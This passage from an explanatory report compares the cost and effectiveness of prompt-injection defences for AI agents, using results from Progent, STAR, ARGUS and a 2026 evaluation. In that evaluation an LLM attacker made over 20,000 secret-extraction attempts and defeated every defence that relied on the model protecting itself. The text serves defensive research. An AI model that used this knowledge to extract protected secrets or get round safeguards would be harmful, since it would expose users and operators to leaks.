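### What the defender pays

Protection against adaptive attackers takes extra computing time and often makes the system less useful. In the Progent test, the defended agents needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and completed 27% of the users' tasks under the standard attack, compared with 45% without the defence. The completion rate for banking tasks was unaffected, but the rate for Slack tasks fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. Some of the drop may be due to the small model that wrote the rules, since Progent's developers had used GPT-4o to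 write them.

Checking content can use fewer tokens. STAR roughly doubled the number of tokens per question, from 17,707 to 36,029, while ARGUS used 7.7 times as many as the undefended group and was less accurate. The extra tokens are needed for every question, including the great majority that nobody attacks. Secret test signals in control engineering have a similar drawback, because they constantly disturb the system to expose an occasional intruder.

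Testing also takes many attempts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model as an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that let no secrets through was an ordinary program that checked each answer before the user saw it, which was tested in 15,000 attacks.

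Unlike most detectors of corrupted messages, that program was given the exact secrets to look for. The contract pipeline could use a similar check only if it had a trusted record of the correct notice period, but then it could read the answer from that record. The result also applies only to the attacker in that test. A developer who changes the model, the rules or the threshold has to repeat the test, because the attacker may find a weakness that the old version didn't have.
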